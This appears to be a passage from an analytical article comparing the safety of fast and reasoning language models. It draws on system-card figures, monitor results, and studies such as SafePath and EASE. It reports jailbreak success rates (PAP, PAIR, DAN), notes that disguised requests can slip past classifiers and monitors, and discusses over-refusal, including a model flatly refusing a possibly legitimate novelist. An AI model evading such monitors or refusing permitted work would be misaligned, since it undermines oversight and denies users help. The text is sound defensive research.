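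The lack of reasoning may not have caused the whole gap. GPT-5.5 Thinking did eight points worse than its predecessor on the hard cases, even though both are reasoning models. Some of GPT-5.5 Thinking's advantage over the fast model could also come from greater caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests in a later test. OpenAI gives no such figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, so nobody outside the company can compare the two models' over-refusal.

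In cybersecurity, by contrast, the fast model did better on both sets, possibly because it was less capable. It completed 76.9% of the simulated network attacks in OpenAI's capability tests, compared with 92.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, and a model that can't produce a working attack may break the policy less often. But lower capability didn't make the fast model safer in biology, where it also did worse on OpenAI's test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures.

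A simpler reason may be that the tests differ. The cybersecurity sets mix harmful and legitimate requests and emphasise ambiguous cases, but OpenAI doesn't divide them into easy and hard. A single biology score would have made the weakness on hard cases much less visible. The cybersecurity scores could hide a similar weakness, except on the synthetic set, where the score was 100%.

### How an average hides the hard cases

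Suppose that 99% of the biology requests a product receives resemble OpenAI's production data and 1% resemble its hard synthetic cases. The overall scores would be

GPT-5.5 Instant: 0.99 × 98.9 + 0.01 × 48.1 = 98.4%

GPT-5.5 Thinking: 0.99 × 99.6 + 0.01 × 81.3 = 99.4%

The overall gap is one point, although the gap on hard cases is 33. For any share h of hard cases, it is

gap = (1 − h) × 0.7 + h × 33.2 percentage points

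If one request in a thousand is hard, the gap is about 0.7 points. Even if one in ten is hard, the gap is only 4 points. A developer who compared the two models on a random sample of traffic might reasonably conclude that the fast one was good enough.

That conclusion could be right for accidental harm, because the average reflects what users ask. But the average is the wrong measure of protection against someone who wants dangerous information, who can choose to send only hard requests. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who sends three hard requests would get at least one unsafe answer 89% of the time from GPT-5.5 Instant and 46% of the time from GPT-5.5 Thinking.

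Models can violate policy far more often on difficult requests than on ordinary ones. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies in representative use would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one violation in 2,100 replies. On the difficult harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.2 Thinking broke the policy about one time in seven. The figures come from different models, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

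### Monitors

A fast model doesn't have to catch every harmful request if another system checks its answers. After seeing GPT-5.5 Instant's results on the synthetic biology cases, OpenAI repeated the tests with its automated safety monitors running.

| Hard synthetic biology cases | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89.4 | 81.3 | 48.1 |
| Model with monitors | 97.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 |

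The gap between the two GPT-5.5 models shrank from 33 points to less than 3, though the fast model still failed about one and a half times as often as the reasoning model. The monitors removed about 85% of the fast model's failures and 73% of the reasoning model's. Perhaps the fast model's failures were more obvious, while the failures that remained after reasoning were also harder for a monitor to recognise.

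The monitors themselves use reasoning. OpenAI describes a two-stage system for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, works out which category of threat the reply belongs to and blocks it if the risk is high. The fast model can answer at once in ordinary conversations, and the system uses reasoning only for the few that the classifier flags. This takes less compute than having the main model reason about everything, but it depends on the classifier recognising the subject, and a well-disguised request could get past both the fast model and the classifier.

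OpenAI also describes a check that can interrupt an answer partway through and let it resume if a closer look finds nothing harmful. In text, the user sees a short delay. On a phone call, the check would cause a silence or come after the caller had already heard part of the answer.

These two-stage monitors cover only biology and cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects the most severe harm. They wouldn't examine the conversation about the sister's bank unless the classifier misclassified it as a cyberattack. Blocking is also cruder than a safe completion because it removes the useful part of an answer along with the dangerous part.

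SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards running. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so the newer system blocked more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. SecureBio's standard for refusal may be stricter than OpenAI's, and SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied in how dangerous they were. Even so, a strong model with monitors can let such requests through.

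### After the Instant models

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying users can adjust how much effort Sol puts into a reply with a slider. OpenAI now runs its safety tests at each model's lowest reasoning setting, "like in instant", because most use happens there. This gives users a better idea of how safe the models are when they answer quickly, but the system card doesn't include the same tests at higher settings, so readers can't tell how extra reasoning would change the results.

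At that setting, Sol gave safe replies to 95.4% of the most dangerous biology requests and 94.5% of dual-use ones. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 95.8% and 92.6%. So the newer model, with little or no reasoning, was about as safe on these requests as the older reasoning model. OpenAI had added training data near the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable requests, where earlier models were weak. But these results don't show that this fixed GPT-5.5 Instant's problem, because the card no longer reports the hard synthetic cases separately.

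The GPT-6 family allows a comparison between a large model and faster, cheaper ones. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Luna its fastest and most cost-efficient model, and presents GPT-6 Sol as a lower-cost alternative to Astra. For the tests in the table, attacking models wrote prompts meant to jailbreak GPT models, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
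|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests, standard test | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Severe biology requests, jailbreaks | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Severe violence, jailbreaks | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity, jailbreaks | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Harmless biology requests answered | 97.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

As with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model falls much further behind on the harder biology test. The gap between Astra and Luna is 1 point on the standard test and 25 points on the harder one. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The result still suggests that making a model cheaper and faster, by any means, may reduce safety on hard cases first.

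OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna refused 4.2% of the harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 12.1% on the severe biology jailbreaks, far below Luna. This shows that reasoning gives little protection against attacks developed to defeat reasoning models. It doesn't show that Luna is safer than a reasoning model in general, because OpenAI chose prompts that were designed to defeat its earlier models.

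### What Anthropic's averages imply

Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models can run with thinking on or off, which would allow a much cleaner comparison. But in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports the average of the two modes. For its Fable and Mythos models, which always think, it reports only results with thinking.

The averages still limit how large the gap can be. If the two modes count equally and their average score is a, neither can exceed 100%, so the worse mode must score at least 2a − 100 and

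gap between the modes ≤ 2 × (100 − a)

Averaged equally over runs with thinking on and off, Sonnet 5 gave harmless replies to 96.65% of harmful single messages, so the two modes differ by at most 6.7 points. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it responded appropriately 63% of the time, so the gap could be as large as 74 points. Anthropic's figures therefore show that turning thinking off makes little difference on single harmful requests, but they give almost no information about its effect in long conversations, where a fast model is more likely to struggle.

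The same reasoning applies to over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, averaged over runs with thinking on and off. Even if all those refusals came with thinking off, the rate in that mode would be only 0.18%. These single messages are probably easier than Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts, but a model can evidently answer a wide range of sensitive questions without thinking and almost never refuse by mistake.

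Models that always think needlessly refused slightly fewer harmless requests, but they did no better on harmful ones. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refused 0.01% and 0.03% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8 and 0.59% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies to 97.46% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. Similarly, three of Ri and colleagues' four models complied more when they thought. The deployed models also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only a hint about the effect of thinking.

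Anthropic does mention one difference between the modes. Opus 5 treated opposing political views more evenly than Opus 4.8 did, and when there was no system prompt, most of the improvement came with thinking off. Here, too, training improved what the model did without reasoning first. The gains were largest in tasks such as persuasive essays, where Opus 4.8 was more likely to treat one side more fully or add disclaimers to only one.

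A system prompt can also help without any thinking tokens. On long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website raised Sonnet 5's rate of appropriate responses from 63% to 90%. They also raised needless refusals in the general test from 0.59% to 1.54%. Jin and colleagues found that putting detailed rules in the prompt could make ordinary chat models easier to jailbreak, so the benefit may depend on how the developer writes the instructions and how well the model has learned to use them. A developer of a fast model could leave some of the policy in the prompt instead of training all of it into the weights, but the model would need time to read it.

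## Does a small amount of reasoning recover what is lost?

OpenAI's low-effort Instant models compromise between full reasoning and none by thinking briefly, but OpenAI's published scores don't show what that thinking contributes. Researchers have tested two such compromises on small open models. One shortens the reasoning for every request, and the other reasons at length, but only about suspicious requests.

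### How short can the reasoning be?

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on safety data with different amounts of reasoning. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless questions that sound alarming. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning chains, first with its default prompt and then with an improved prompt to look for risks and refuse firmly. GPT-4o wrote the short chains and also filled in a template with a restatement of the request, a yes or no for each of eight categories of harm, and a verdict. In the last set, every harmful question got an empty thinking section and the same one-sentence refusal.

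The tests used 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with the PAP and PAIR jailbreaks, and 150 new harmless prompts from XSTest. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, in per cent.

| Reasoning in the training data | DeepSeek 7B student | DeepSeek 8B student | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
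| Long, default prompt | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
| Long, improved prompt | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| Short | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Template | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
| None | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

Short chains and templates worked about as well as the improved long chains. Averaged over the four models, attack success was 6.8% with short chains, 4.2% with templates, and 5.7% with improved long chains. Over-refusal was 6.9%, 9.4%, and 7.5%, respectively. These differences are small for tests of this size.

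The default long chains did much worse, largely because of a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation. In this pattern, the reasoning rejects the harmful core of a request but considers going along with its framing, such as a persona or a story. Removing every other kind of flawed reasoning from the 7B student's data didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

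Weak vacillation can look much like planning a safe completion. For example, a model that decided to write the locksmith story without the lock-picking details would count as vacillating weakly. Training on data cleaned in this way may therefore teach a student to refuse requests that it could have partly answered, and this would not show up in either column of error rates.

The bottom row seems to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that some written reasoning is essential, but the models in that row weren't fast models. They skipped the thinking only when they recognised a request as harmful, and otherwise could reason their way to an unsafe answer. They also had less text to learn from, since the fixed refusal has a length of 17 and the short responses average 155. And Qwen3-14B had its lowest attack success rate after training without reasoning, although its score on programming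 problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

The training also shortened the reasoning only for harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses to the 100 harmless questions, and their average length was over 1,400. The models therefore learned to reason briefly about harmful requests and at length about harmless ones, which is the opposite of what a voice assistant needs.

### An eight-token cue

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller intervention, training models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". Training covered only those tokens and left the rest of the reasoning unconstrained. Training took 1.5 minutes for DeepSeek's 8B student model and about four minutes for the 7B one.

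PAIR's success rate against the 8B student fell from 95.0% to 26.3%, and the DAN jailbreaks' success rate fell from 82.7% to 5.7%. The model had learned to use the cue selectively and repeated it when a request was difficult. The cue appeared 0.2 times per mathematics problem, 1.7 times per openly harmful request and more than eight times per PAIR attack.

The wording of the cue affected the results. When Jeung and colleagues trained the model to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, it gave fewer harmful answers, but it scored 47.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 84.0% with the original cue, because it had begun to treat ordinary problems as dangerous.

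Later results are less favourable. *ThinkSafe* retrained the same 8B student with SafePath and found that harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%, whereas Jeung and colleagues had reported a fall from 37.3% to zero. The results differ possibly because *ThinkSafe* updated only a small set of added weights, which may not be enough for a method with so little training. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found that SafePath also cut Qwen3-8B's average output on a set of hard science questions from about 7,550 tokens to 4,870, even though the method is meant to leave ordinary reasoning alone.

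Ri and colleagues tested a version that needs no training and inserts the cue at the start of the reasoning for every prompt. Each cell shows the percentage before and after.

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 |

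The cue made all four models more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests. It also made them deliberate less. Changes of direction that affected the verdict were 85% less frequent in Olmo's reasoning and 64% less frequent in Phi's. Inserting the cue seems to push a model towards refusing without improving its judgment, though training a model to produce the cue selectively may work better.

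### How much delay does this add?

The next table gives the delay that reasoning adds at 100 tokens a second. It uses the average lengths in Zhang and colleagues' training sets, which appear to be in tokens. These lengths include the final refusal, so they slightly overstate the length of the reasoning.

| What the model writes first | Tokens | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| SafePath's cue | 8 | 0.1 seconds |
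| Short reasoning | 155 | 1.6 seconds |
| Template | 176 | 1.8 seconds |
| Long reasoning, improved prompt | 397 | 4.0 seconds |
| Long reasoning, default prompt | 566 | 5.7 seconds |

A voice assistant can allow its language model about half a second, which is only enough time for the cue. SafePath's cue doesn't make the model fast, because the model's usual reasoning follows it. Finishing an average template in half a second would require about 350 tokens a second, and the one template in ten that has 251 tokens or more would require over 500.

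A developer could probably speed up the template, because most of it is the same every time. Software could insert the names of the eight categories, and the model would generate only the yes or no after each. The model can read inserted text in parallel, as it reads a prompt, so the checklist would need about eight generated tokens. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. It would save less time if the model still had to restate the request in its own words, and that restatement may be the most useful part when a request is disguised.

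### EASE

The alternative is to reason rarely. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to reason about jailbreaks and answer everything else directly. It is intended for phones and other small devices, where a model must respond quickly with little computing power.

Shi and colleagues first looked for a good teacher by using six large models in turn to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B to reason about safety, then testing it on 250 jailbreak prompts. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, even when the chat models were instructed to write out their reasoning. The best teacher was DeepSeek's 14B distilled model, ahead of the 32B one and DeepSeek-R1 itself. Shi and colleagues suggest that a small model can't follow the more complex reasoning of a much stronger one. But DeepSeek's 7B distilled model was a poor teacher, even after they filtered out its harmful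 answers. Pathmanathan and Huang found no such regular pattern, so developers may have to choose a teacher by experiment.

The first phase of training follows the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. It trains the student on the teacher's responses to 10,000 harmful requests, filtered with Llama Guard 3. After this phase the student reasons about almost everything, including simple sentence-completion questions.

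The second phase teaches it when to reason. Shi and colleagues gave the original student, as it was before the first phase, 10,000 disguised harmful requests and recorded which ones it answered harmfully. They then fine-tuned the student from the first phase on three kinds of example:

- 1,500 of the disguised requests that had fooled the original, with the teacher's reasoning and answer
- 1,000 openly harmful requests, with an immediate refusal
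- 1,750 ordinary tasks, with an immediate answer

Training minimises −log q(z, y | x) on the examples with reasoning and minimises the answer-only loss, −log q(y | x), on the rest. The model chooses whether to reason when it generates its first token, which either opens a thinking section or begins the reply.

The table compares EASE with training on the final answers without the reasoning, which is close to answer-only distillation, and with deliberative alignment, where the model always reasons. WildChat contains malicious requests that real users sent to ChatGPT, and HellaSwag tests everyday common sense.

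| Student and training | WildJailbreak, attack success (%) | DAN, attack success (%) | WildChat, attack success (%) | HellaSwag, tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 42.8 | 8.4 | 32.2 | 29 |
| Answers only | 23.3 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 30 |
| Always reasons | 11.7 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 46.7 | 13.1 | 29.2 | 37 |
| Answers only | 18.5 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 27 |
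| Always reasons | 11.2 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 331 |
| EASE | 5.4 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 32.5 | 12.2 | 40.3 | 27 |
| Answers only | 12.7 | 9.4 | 26.1 | 29 |
| Always reasons | 11.1 | 5.6 | 21.9 | 340 |
| EASE | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 33 |

EASE was safer than answers-only training in every case and usually safer than constant reasoning, while using about a tenth as many tokens on ordinary questions. It saved less on jailbreaks, where it often reasoned. On WildJailbreak, the 1.5B model's responses averaged 367 tokens, compared with 542 when it always reasoned. General ability hardly changed.

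The lead over constant reasoning probably comes from the choice of teacher. When Shi and colleagues left out the second phase, so that their own 1.5B model reasoned about everything, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the full method, a difference of about eight prompts in 2,000. Selective reasoning was therefore almost as safe as constant reasoning on this test. When they chose the examples for reasoning at random instead of using the student's failures, the attack success rate was 10.2%.

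They didn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission. The training data has no harmless requests that sound alarming, and all the examples with reasoning come from harmful requests, so the model may learn to refuse whenever it reasons. One published example shows how this might affect safe completions. A user asks for a sample letter intended to frighten a minority community, supposedly for a novel. The model's reasoning includes the possibility that the user is sincere and a plan to offer help with other parts of the book, but its reply is just "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

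Selective reasoning also shortens the average delay more than the longest one. Constant reasoning added 286 tokens to the 1.5B model's HellaSwag responses, or 2.9 seconds at 100 tokens a second. If 2% of requests trigger that much reasoning, the average delay rises by 0.06 seconds, but the users who make those requests still wait almost three seconds longer. A spoken "let me check that" would fill perhaps the first second.

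### Can a model tell when it needs to think?

A model that reasons only on hard cases has to identify them before it has reasoned. A well-disguised request is hard because it looks easy, and if the model initially judges it to be easy, it never does the reasoning that would have revealed the disguise.

Suppose a model fails on 50% of hard cases without reasoning and 20% with it, and doesn't notice that it should think on one hard case in five. If the cases it misses are no worse than the others, it fails on

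0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

But if the disguises that escape notice are also the ones that always succeed, it fails on

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%

In the second case, selective reasoning loses more than half of the benefit of constant reasoning.

*First Token Matters* provides some evidence for the objection. It describes SafeToken, a defence that acts as the model starts to reason. SafeToken works when the model detects the risk but fails to act on it. It does much less against strong jailbreaks, probably because they change the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

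The best reply is that noticing a doubtful request may be easier than resolving it. A model can notice that the question about banks' login codes needs care just by detecting that it concerns getting past a bank's security, but to resolve the question it has to work out which details would help a thief. Thinking too readily also does less harm than refusing too readily, because it only keeps users waiting, so a developer can set the threshold for thinking much lower than the threshold for refusing.

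Separate classifiers can detect harmful requests quickly. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a classifier that caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak without writing any reasoning. *SafeThinker* (2026) uses a gateway that separates low-risk requests from uncertain ones and adds almost no delay on mathematics and database tasks.

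*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also separates noticing a problem from resolving it. A scoring model checks each reasoning step and inserts "Wait, think safely" only if the step looks unsafe. For one model that reasons about images and text, this cut the attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7%, and across models, intervening in the first three steps was usually enough. A neutral phrase such as "Wait, think again" didn't work. However, a fast model writes no reasoning for a scoring model to check, so it has to detect the problem from the request alone.

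EASE tests the reply more directly, because the same model both notices when a request needs reasoning and resolves it. Each cell shows how often the model chose to reason, then the attack success rate, both as percentages. The PAP and PAIR rows each use 50 harmful requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
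| StrongREJECT, openly harmful | 0.6 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 0.3 | 4.5 / 0.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 80.0 / 6.9 | 78.2 / 5.4 | 81.3 / 3.4 |
| PAP | 46.0 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 2.0 | 68.0 / 4.0 |
| PAIR | 55.0 / 2.0 | 42.0 / 2.0 | 48.0 / 0.0 |
| DAN | 30.0 / 3.5 | 38.4 / 2.6 | 27.3 / 4.4 |
| WildChat | 13.8 / 11.9 | 26.8 / 12.2 | 47.0 / 8.4 |

The models learned to distinguish jailbreaks from openly harmful requests, and they never reasoned on the ordinary tasks. They reasoned on about 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts, which came from the same collection as the disguised requests they had trained on. On PAP and PAIR, which they hadn't trained on, they reasoned only 42% to 68% of the time. The models are evidently worse at noticing a jailbreak when the disguise is unfamiliar, as the objection predicts.

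But few of the missed jailbreaks succeeded. The 1.5B model answered 45% of the PAIR prompts without reasoning, but only 2% of all the PAIR attacks worked. Even if every successful WildJailbreak attack was one it hadn't reasoned about, the model still responded safely to about two-thirds of the WildJailbreak prompts it answered directly. So the model can still respond safely when it doesn't reason about a jailbreak, and the calculation above is too pessimistic for these tests.

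The WildChat results are more worrying. The prompts come from real users, and the 1.5B model reasoned about only one in seven of them, although attacks succeeded about one time in eight. More reasoning might not have helped much, since the 1.5B model trained to reason about every prompt failed about as often. The published figures don't show how many of the successful attacks the models had reasoned about, so we can't tell how much harm the circularity does.

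*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the loss from not thinking is visible only if the thinking model also runs. A developer could therefore measure this loss by taking a random sample of the requests that a fast model answered directly, running the reasoning on them afterwards and comparing the answers. This would not delay any responses. The disagreements would reveal disguises that the fast model had missed, and they could become new training examples, though only for disguises that the reasoning can detect.
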